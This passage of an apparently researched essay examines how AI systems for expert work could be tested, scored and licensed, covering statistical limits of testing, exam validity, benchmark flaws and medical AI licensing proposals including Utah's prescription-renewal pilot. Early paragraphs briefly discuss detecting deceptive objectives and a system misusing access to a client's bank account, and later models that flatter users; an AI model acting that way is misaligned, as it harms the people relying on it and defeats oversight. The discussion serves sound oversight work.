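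For this last reason, Seth and Sankarapu want a pilot scheme to combine probes with two other kinds of evidence. Verifiers would disable parts of the model to see whether the safe behaviour depends on them, and would compare the model before and after safety training. Even so, Seth and Sankarapu think interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself, and that parts of their scheme are not feasible for the largest models.

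The two camps disagree less than they appear to. *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and rejects it only as a universal requirement. The piano teacher mostly needs to know whether the tax advice is accurate, which tests can establish. It is much harder to determine from outside whether a system would misuse access to her bank account in circumstances that no tester had created.

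The same problem exists with people, since no examination can rule out that a newly qualified adviser intends to defraud clients. People accept this risk partly because they know a lot about human motives, and partly because one dishonest adviser can reach only so many clients. External checks therefore justify only some of the reliance on human experts, and background knowledge about people justifies the rest, so the second premise is too strong as it stands. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about language models, so trust in them has to depend more on external checks.

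### Copies, sanctions and repeated tests

Even where the same checks are possible, they may work differently on machines. Identical copies of a model tend to make the same errors, so a second copy's agreement adds little, as with the disciple's agreement in Goldman's example. The errors may also all affect the same kind of client in every office that uses the model. But a developer who finds such an error can correct every copy at once, while retraining thousands of advisers takes years.

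Sanctions do not carry over directly from human experts to models either. A doctor who may lose her licence has a reason to be careful with the next patient, but a model has no career to protect. Audits and inspections can therefore motivate only the companies that build and use the software. This is why Konrad and colleagues insist on a "deployer of record", an organisation that answers for each use. A fine might lead that organisation to test more carefully, or the organisation might just treat it as a cost of doing business.

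Software is in one respect much easier to examine than people. Testers can run it on thousands of cases and repeat each one with a single detail changed, such as a patient's sex, to see whether the answer changes. A human candidate would get tired and remember the earlier version. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, build on this advantage with a certification scheme modelled on aviation. They claim that their statistical tools can put an auditable upper limit on a system's failure rate without access to its internals. Any such limit depends on how closely the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use.

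Testing also requires many more cases when failures must be very rare. To rule out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence, testers need about 3/p randomly chosen cases without a single failure. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 3,000 cases, which is feasible for software but rarely for a person. A rate of 1 in a million requires 3 million cases, and someone has to know the right answer to each. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the usual requirement for critical computer-based control systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing to that level would require about 3 billion cases, which would take about 95 years at one test per second.

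Checking a system's stated confidence also gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to learn from. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) derives a limit on how precisely anyone can measure calibration error. For a model with error rate ε and m test cases, the smallest achievable uncertainty is proportional to (ε/m)^(1/3). To keep this uncertainty proportional to the error rate, testers need 100 times as many test cases for a model with a tenth of the error rate. The result comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher, but it fits the simpler point that rare events take a lot of data to measure.

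Engineers of critical systems compensate for the limits of testing by also understanding the design almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, so they recommend relying on the model less. Simpler components, which engineers can analyse in the conventional way, would guard the model by blocking unacceptable outputs. For example, a fixed dose limit on a program that prescribes antibiotics would stop a tenfold overdose, though not the choice of the wrong antibiotic. Guards are harder to build when they must recognise the surroundings, as in a self-driving car, because this usually requires machine learning too.

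### Scoring a deployment

Konrad and colleagues turn the analogy into a scoring scheme called Verification Coverage. It has six components, each scored 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a single 0 is enough to withhold authorisation. They chose this rule over an average because strength in one component cannot make up for the absence of another. For example, a wrongly refused applicant with nobody to appeal to has no recourse, even if the system is very accurate.

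For example, suppose 12 of the 400 files the auditors sampled for the piano teacher's tax system concerned foreign income, which the licence does not cover.

| Component | Evidence for the tax system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage: does real use stay within the authorised tasks? | 97% of the audited files did | 1 |
| Verifier strength: can someone check the outputs? | Examiners used unseen cases, and an adviser signs every draft | 1 |
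| Monitoring: would anyone detect failures and drift? | Advisers' corrections are counted every month | 1 |
| Accountability: is a named party responsible? | The company holds the licence | 1 |
| Contestability: can affected people get reasons and appeal? | Clients have no such procedure | 0 |
| Revocation: are there triggers for withdrawal, set in advance? | The licensing body can withdraw the licence, but has not said when it would | 0 |

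With equal weights, the average is 0.67, but the lowest score is 0, so the system should not be in use. The profile also shows what to repair. The company could let clients ask a second adviser to review a draft, and the licensing body could announce that it will suspend the licence if advisers correct more than 6 drafts in 100 in any month. That rule would have stopped the system in June, when advisers were correcting 9 in 100. Making only one of these repairs would raise the average to 0.83 but leave the lowest score at 0.

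Some of the scores of 1 are debatable. Domain coverage is a proportion with no set pass mark, so a strict assessor could score 97% as 0. The monthly count missed the clients with foreign income. The scheme mostly records whether safeguards exist, so someone still has to check whether they work. If the advisers began to sign drafts without reading them, for example, verifier strength would stay at 1 because the check would still formally exist.

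*The Open-Box Fallacy* also grades five existing regimes as high, medium or low on each component. Medicine in the United States is high on three but low on monitoring: a 2024 review of 692 AI devices found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study for surveillance after approval. Criminal justice is low on four. Credit, employment and autonomous systems each have one low grade. If low counts as 0, all five regimes fail, and medicine gets the same overall score as criminal justice. The full profile of grades shows the difference between them, so Konrad and colleagues want assessors to publish it first. They describe the grades as illustrative, not measurements.

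The rule may be stricter than the human practice it imitates. Many professional bodies can strike off a member, but few say in advance what error rate would lead them to do it, so many human experts would probably score 0 on revocation. Defenders of the scheme can answer that background knowledge about people makes up for some of the gaps in the checks on human experts.

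## What passing an examination shows

The examining body in the tax example tested the system on cases the developer had never seen, then granted a licence. It inferred from a few hundred answers how the system would handle thousands of cases that nobody would examine. Such an inference can fail because the sample is too small to reveal rare errors. It can also fail because the examination measures something other than the ability the work requires, in which case a larger sample does not help.

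### How many cases a clean record needs

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of the cases it might meet, and examiners draw n of them at random. It gets any one case right with probability 1 − p, and all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. Examiners who see a clean record want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is the solution of:

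(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. The earlier figure of 3/p cases is the same rule solved for n.

A single failure raises the limit by more than half. Examiners now have to consider how likely the system was to fail at most once, which adds a second term to the equation:

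(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The solution is about 4.74/n. The same method gives limits for larger numbers of failures.

| Failures observed | Upper limit after 300 cases | Upper limit after 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

One failure in 300 cases is an observed rate of 0.33%, but the true rate could be almost five times that. To keep the 1% limit, examiners would need to extend the examination from 300 cases to about 474, with no second failure.

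A pass is weaker evidence when it follows repeated attempts. A system that fails on 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without an error. If a developer submits 20 such systems, each to a fresh set of 300 cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A register that showed the pass but not the 19 other attempts would mislead readers.

A developer whose system fails once will usually want to correct the error and keep credit for the cases it got right. This is risky because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a correction can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in the corrected program except to run it for a long time without a failure. Retraining a language model can change its answers on unrelated subjects, so the safest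 policy is to restart the count of correct cases from zero.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the examiners produce 300 questions by rewording each of 30 cases ten times. If the system gets all ten versions of a case right or all ten wrong, the examination gives only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

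The cases must also be representative of those the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. If the tax system passes 3,000 domestic cases, examiners can put its failure rate on domestic income below 0.1%. But if 3% of its clients have foreign income, and it gets half of their cases wrong, its overall failure rate could be as high as 1.6%.

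Finally, the rule holds only if the examiners recognise every failure. If they notice only 60% of wrong answers, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n. This is a concern for systems whose wrong answers are well argued, like the recommendations that impressed graders in the Boston Consulting Group experiment.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aircraft control engineers reached the limits of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years to see one failure.

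They then asked whether testers could shorten the wait by correcting faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six faults had reduced the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 corrections, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it improves reliability less.

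Another way to avoid very long tests is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one case in a million, two of them will fail together on about three cases in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson, whose experiment Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason even separately written programs fail together is that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure is a sign that the next is likely to fail too. A firm that runs three language models and accepts the majority answer should expect the same problem, and it cannot measure very rare shared failures without running very long tests.

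Littlewood and Strigini also treated the problem as one of updating beliefs. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about a program, and the program then runs for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

It therefore has only an even chance of lasting as long again. The formula also works approximately for numbers of cases. After 3,000 clean cases, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next 30,000 will be is about 9%.

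An observer can reach stronger conclusions only by starting with stronger beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must believe almost as much before the test begins. A developer's reputation does not justify that belief. If its last n products all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it, which is 86% after five successes. They consider even this optimistic, because a new product is rarely similar enough to the old ones.

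Automated advice seems easier to test than flight control because it is used less often. An aircraft's software handles ten or more inputs a second, whereas a tax system might produce one return per client each year, so a fast computer could run through centuries of a client's use in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli accept that very slow systems can in theory be tested to extreme levels in this way, but add that someone must determine whether each answer is correct. If a tax adviser can mark 20 drafts a day, 3,000 drafts take 150 working days. The 3 million drafts needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would take one adviser about 680 years.

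*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises that testers can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability with it. Most expert work does not need that level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons make mistakes quite often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. An examination of a few thousand well-chosen cases can show that a system's ordinary error rate is no higher than a professional's, but not that the system will never recommend a fatal dose.

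### Whether examinations predict how doctors practise

Examiners need to know whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure (construct validity). One way to find out is to check whether people with higher scores later do better work (predictive validity). Medicine has some of the best evidence on this, because researchers can link doctors' examination scores to complaints and patient deaths years later.

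In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. In that examination, observers watched the doctors interview and examine people trained to act as patients. The doctors had also taken a written examination with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 problems in clinical decision-making. By 2005, patients had filed 1,116 complaints, and regulators investigated them and retained 696 as valid.

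The researchers calculated how much the rate of retained complaints rose when a doctor's score was two standard deviations lower. They adjusted for sex, specialty, province and whether the doctor had trained abroad.

| Part of the examinations | Relative rate of complaints (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Written: clinical decision-making | 1.51 (1.25–1.84) |
| Clinical skills: communication | 1.38 (1.18–1.61) |
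| Written: multiple choice | 1.25 (1.03–1.50) |
| Clinical skills: problem-solving | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) |
| Clinical skills: taking a history and examining the patient | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |

A relative rate of 1.51 means 51% more complaints. The last two parts did not predict complaints, although both look much like a doctor's work. For complaints about the quality of care, the relative rate was 1.77 for decision-making and 1.29 for multiple choice, and the latter was not statistically significant. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the decision-making problems predicted complaints best because their writers deliberately chose the points in a case where doctors tend to make harmful mistakes. The weaker result for multiple choice is a reason for caution about medical benchmarks for language models, many of which consist of multiple-choice questions.

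Even the useful scores are weak predictors for any one doctor. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had about one retained complaint for every 23 years of practice, compared with one for every 40 years in the top quarter. About two-thirds of the retained complaints concerned doctors outside the bottom quarter. The communication score came from only three or four of the 20 cases, which made it rather unreliable, so the true relationship may be stronger than the one the researchers measured.

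Deaths are a more serious outcome than complaints and less open to interpretation. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) covers graduates of foreign medical schools who treated patients in Pennsylvania hospitals. Across about 61,000 hospitalisations, patients had about a 4% lower risk of death when their doctor had scored one standard deviation higher on the clinical knowledge part of the United States licensing examination, after adjusting for severity of illness and differences between doctors and between hospitals.

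A later study by Norcini and colleagues covered nearly 197,000 hospitalisations and put the reduction in the odds of death at 5.5%. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the same data with a method that separates the influence of doctors from that of hospitals. In a sample of 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, they found a reduction of 6% (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 27 in every 1,000 of these patients died, this amounts to between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000. They attributed only about 5% of the variation in mortality to differences between doctors, and 12% to differences between hospitals. The researchers work with the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that its examination is valid.

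*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared newly trained hospital doctors' scores on a specialist examination with the ratings their training programmes had given them. It covered 6,898 doctors and 455,120 hospitalisations of older patients. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of examination scores were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The ratings were not significantly associated with mortality, even though they came from people who had seen the doctors at work. The ratings may capture other qualities, however. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, a study of 9,340 doctors, found that those with the lowest ratings for professionalism and communication were more likely to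 receive many complaints.

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to doctors, and high-scoring doctors may differ in ways the researchers could not adjust for. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* also argues that explaining patients' outcomes by one doctor's score oversimplifies work that many people do together. Still, studies in two countries, measuring different outcomes, found consistent evidence that human licensing examinations modestly predict practice. Nearly all the doctors in these studies had passed, so the results mostly compare higher and lower passing scores. The difference between doctors who passed and those who failed could be larger.

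### GPT-4 and the bar examination

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar examination, the test that American lawyers must pass. Fast Company Middle East reports that the claim drew on a study led by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz, in which GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400. States set their pass marks between 260 and 272.

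Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that GPT-4's percentile was inflated because it was compared with people who sat the examination in Illinois in February. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score lower than candidates in general. The pattern persists, with an Illinois pass rate of 41% in February 2026 (ABA Journal, *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*, 2026). According to Tech Brew (2024), Martínez placed GPT-4 at the 69th percentile when compared with July candidates.

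Against only those who had passed, he placed it much lower. EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025) quotes his estimates as about the 45th percentile overall, the 69th on the multiple-choice section and the 15th on the written sections. Martínez thought the written sections the better evidence of a lawyer's competence because they are closer to a lawyer's work. The original researchers rejected his conclusion when he published an earlier draft, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

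Most of this dispute is about the comparison group. Candidates pass by reaching a set score, not a percentile, and 297 is well above every state's pass mark. Martínez also questioned the score itself, but even if the score is right, neither side had evidence about how well GPT-4 would serve a client.

Newer models score much higher. In March 2026, the legal software company Descrybe tested its own product and three general models, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 200 multiple-choice bar questions. According to Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), the general models each missed between 13 and 23 questions, and its own product missed none. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 200 questions is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, even if the seller's test was fair. On law school finals at the University of Maryland,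 OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B, and a year later GPT-5.5 was not noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*

Models score much lower on practical legal tasks. In *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, Harvey, another legal software company, counts a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion experts set, including those for facts, citations and structure. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. Work that fails can still meet most of the criteria. If a task has 30 criteria and a model meets each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 30 only about 8% of the time. Many human drafts might fail by the same standard. But a lawyer who has to find the one missing citation cannot treat the draft as finished, and a bar score of 90% does not show how often drafts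 will have such gaps.

### Why a score can mean less for a model

One reason is that a model may have trained on the questions. Past examination papers, practice questions and their answers are all over the internet, and developers collect their training text from there. If a model remembers the answers to a fraction c of the questions, and answers a fraction a of the others correctly, its score is:

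c + (1 − c)a

A model that has memorised half of the examination questions and gets 60% of the rest right scores 80%, the same as a model that has memorised none and gets 80% right. Only the second will get 80% of new cases right. Human candidates also study past papers, but they can memorise far fewer questions. Examiners can avoid the problem by writing new questions after the model's training has ended and keeping them secret, although they risk revealing the questions each time they test the model through the developer's own service.

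The other reason, which would remain even if every question were new, is that an examination tests a small part of what a job requires, so a pass shows competence only if the other necessary abilities accompany the tested ones. In people, grip strength is a fair indicator of general muscular strength, but a bench vice grips harder than any person and cannot lift anything. The relationship between grip and general strength is a fact about human bodies, so nobody can assume it holds for a vice.

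The link between examination scores and good practice is likewise a finding about doctors, and even among them some skills are only loosely connected. Tamblyn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between communication and the overall written score. They estimated that it would be 0.23 if both tests were perfectly reliable, by dividing 0.14 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, 0.92 and 0.41. A good written score is therefore weak evidence of how well a doctor talks to patients.

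Examiners do not test everything a doctor needs, however. They leave much of it to medical school and supervised practice, and they skip what almost any candidate can do, such as noticing that two notes describe different patients or remembering what someone said five minutes ago. Examiners cannot assume that a language model has these basic abilities. The models in Ahuja's study, for example, performed similarly overall but very differently on reconciliation. An examination for software therefore has to cover skills that would not be worth testing in people.

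Better models tend to score higher on many tests at once, so examination scores are useful for a rough ranking. But a licence for a particular task requires evidence about that task, because there can be large exceptions to this general tendency.

### Faults in the test itself

Examinations sometimes mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having programmers screen an older benchmark for unfair problems, and developers used it as a leading measure of coding ability for more than a year.

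In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability usefully. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a detail that the problem had not mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

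The auditors chose problems that were hard for models, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If the tests for those problems accepted only the expected solution, a programmer who solved everything correctly in a different way would score about 84%. A model that remembered the expected solutions could score higher. At the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect better memory, and developers trying to raise their scores would be working towards the wrong goal.

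Professional examining bodies try out new questions on candidates before counting them, and drop those that strong candidates get wrong as often as weak ones. Many AI benchmarks get less care. For the 2025 review *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but lacked a clear and agreed definition of them, so nobody could tell whether the questions tested those qualities. Only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is a real difference or luck in the choice of questions.

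### Testing the people who use the system

A medical examination for a chatbot usually puts a complete description of the case into the prompt. Real users have to decide what to mention and what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what condition might be responsible and what they should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as an internet search.

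When given the scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than the people who used their own sources.

Some participants left out important symptoms, and some did not use the model's correct suggestions. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model gave them opposite advice. Scores on medical examination questions did not predict these failures. Conversations in which a second model played the patient did not predict them either, which is a reason for caution about any result from synthetic consultations, including Doctorina's.

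The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. Only another trial with current models would show how much has changed. The participants were also healthy people reading about someone else's illness, and a person in pain might describe it more fully or follow advice more carefully. The design is easy to copy in other fields. For example, examiners of the tax system could recruit self-employed people, let each describe their affairs in their own words, and mark the return they would actually have filed.

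## Licences with limited scope, supervised practice and withdrawal

An examination result records how a system performed on one set of cases. A licence adds conditions, most of which address something the examination cannot establish. A defined scope limits the system to the kinds of task the examiners tested. Supervised practice shows how it handles real cases while someone can still stop its mistakes. Renewal requires the holder to produce fresh evidence, and a disciplinary body can restrict or withdraw the licence when results are bad. Liability rules determine who pays for the harm that still occurs, which gives that party a reason to prevent it.

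### Two proposals for licensing medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software as a medical device and measures its performance on a fixed set of tasks. This suits a program that only looks for lesions in lung scans, but a language model may interpret a laboratory result, suggest a dose and counsel the patient in one conversation. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, the physician Eric Bressman (2026) pointed out that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI model.

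In November 2025, Bressman and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that AI be licensed much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would first pass "AI national board examinations" in predefined competencies, then serve a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited centre. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could set tighter limits, and could switch the system off if it missed local targets. A digital board would handle complaints, put systems on probation, order corrections or revoke licences, and keep a public database of its actions.

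Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed this approach in *JAMA* in April 2026 and added a pass mark. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The clinic's AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialist examination. It would then see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps in that clinic, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would expire after one or two years.

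This pass mark is stricter than the one for doctors, since about half of human candidates score below the median. But it may not exclude many leading models. Bressman himself wrote in April that passing a board-style examination "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models can excel at test questions and still invent facts or flatter users in practice. So most of the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised stage.

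Both groups want national standards. Bergman and colleagues propose that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. States would keep control of scope, supervision and enforcement. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal digital licensing board, but they also give existing bodies a role. The FDA could assess systems before release, which would spare developers 50 separate applications, and state medical boards could discipline the systems after release.

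Bressman and colleagues propose a sliding scale of liability. The supervising clinician and the institution are liable for a system's errors when it has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function. Liability moves to the developer as the system gains autonomy, for example in low-risk work. This makes whoever had the best chance to prevent an error liable for it, provided that supervisors have time to supervise. A doctor who must approve a renewal every 20 seconds would be liable for errors they had little chance of noticing, and the developer would have less reason to make errors easy to find. Bergman puts "real responsibility" on the institution that deploys the system, and wants it to test the system on its own patients before relying on the vendor's figures.

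### A model bill that presumes permission

The Cicero Institute, an American policy organisation, has drafted *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) for state legislatures. The bill would license the company that runs a clinical AI service. The licence would state how autonomous the service may be, from L0 for voluntary licensees to L3 for systems that diagnose and prescribe without routine human oversight. ALEC, which circulates model laws to state legislators, has posted an almost identical bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It is a member's draft and does not become official ALEC policy unless ALEC's board approves it. The two bills differ much less from each other than from the proposals in the medical journals.

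| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero and ALEC drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Tests of predefined competencies | Human median on medical examinations | Application with insurance, bond and safety benchmarks |
| Supervised stage | Pilot in an accredited centre | Set number of patients in the clinic | Provisional licence, normally for two years |
| Licensing authority | Ideally a federal digital board | New federal office | State official, advised by a board the governor appoints |
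| Continuing checks | Benchmarks rerun every year | Renewal every one or two years | Annual performance reports |
| Who answers for errors | Clinician and institution first, developer as autonomy grows | Much of the responsibility on the deploying institution | Licensed company, with a cap on some damages during the provisional stage |

The journal proposals and the Cicero draft differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the journal proposals, a system may not practise until it has shown that it is competent. The Cicero draft presumes that AI services are authorised unless the regulator identifies a specific risk supported by data. If the regulator takes longer than 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 where research ethics reviewers are involved, the company automatically gets a provisional licence. It only has to swear that it meets the minimum requirements, and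 the licence lasts up to 90 days or until the regulator decides. A rule that restricts what licensees may do needs six votes from the nine-member board, so any four members can block it, but relaxing a rule needs no such majority.

Cicero's reason is that delay also harms people. Patients already wait too long for care or live where there are no specialists, and many will use unregulated chatbots if nothing better is available. As safeguards, the draft requires a company to have malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, for instance $1 million per incident, and to show performance at least as good as a human's before it gets a full licence. The company must also have a plan for its patients in case it fails or loses its licence. This plan makes withdrawal more credible, because without one a regulator may hesitate to shut down a service that thousands of people depend on.

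Other clauses weaken the supervised stage. The regulator may limit a new service to certain places or a maximum number of patients, but those limits do not apply to a consenting patient whose doctor attests to a "high-need" condition, which includes having several chronic illnesses. Some of the patients most easily harmed by a mistake could therefore be among the first to use the service. Companies must also keep a copy of every version of their system for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. But the requirement exempts parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model, and in many products the exempt part would be the one that made the decision.

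### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah has gone further than any of these proposals by letting AI take part in prescribing. In 2024, its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to suspend rules for companies that want to test AI. The office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which markets an AI doctor, and the pilot began in January 2026. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. Federal rules might also apply, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

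The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks this against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may renew only about 190 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, and may not start a treatment or change a dose.

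To support its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or chat. Its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors. The study also tested decisions about new complaints rather than prescription renewals. Renewing a heart medicine, for example, requires knowing whether the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed since the last prescription.

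The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of these numbers differ. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, according to a repost on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). That would be a much larger sample than 250 patients in total. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no figure that Doctronic must reach.

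Even a clean record on 250 renewals in each class would be modest evidence, because by the 3/n rule it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.2%. This limit applies only to the average across the class. The drug list includes more than 35 cardiovascular drugs, from ordinary blood pressure tablets to flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms and can cause dangerous ones. If only five of the 250 renewals were for flecainide and all five were correct, the failure rate for that drug could still be as high as 45%.

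### The first results

In May, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of them and overly cautious in 31%. Physicians therefore agreed with the system's decision in about 85% of all cases.

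The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. When a reviewer did not accept a recommendation, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. This procedure can only raise the rate of agreement, because second physicians did not review renewals the first had approved. If they had, and had objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the recommended renewals.

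*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to its medical board, notes that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but a decision can match a physician's and still be wrong. The table gives two invented sets of results for 1,000 recommended renewals, both with 91% agreement.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe renewals the system recommended | 30 | 150 |
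| Unsafe renewals the physician objected to | 10 | 90 |
| Safe renewals the physician objected to | 80 | 0 |
| Agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Unsafe renewals both approved | 20 | 60 |
| System's recommendations that were safe | 97% | 85% |

In Utah, the physicians judged the renewals using information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the system failed to find out about it, the physician would probably miss it too and agree with the system. Finding such errors requires evidence that neither of them used, such as the patient's full medical record or what happened to the patient afterwards.

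The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts the importance of kidney tests, blood pressure readings and hospital discharge notes, which a database of dispensed drugs does not contain. It considers such data most useful in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does. The office still decided not to require access to the full record, arguing that Utah already lets pharmacists issue some emergency refills without it and that many patients have no regular doctor to supply it. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and document why any decline.

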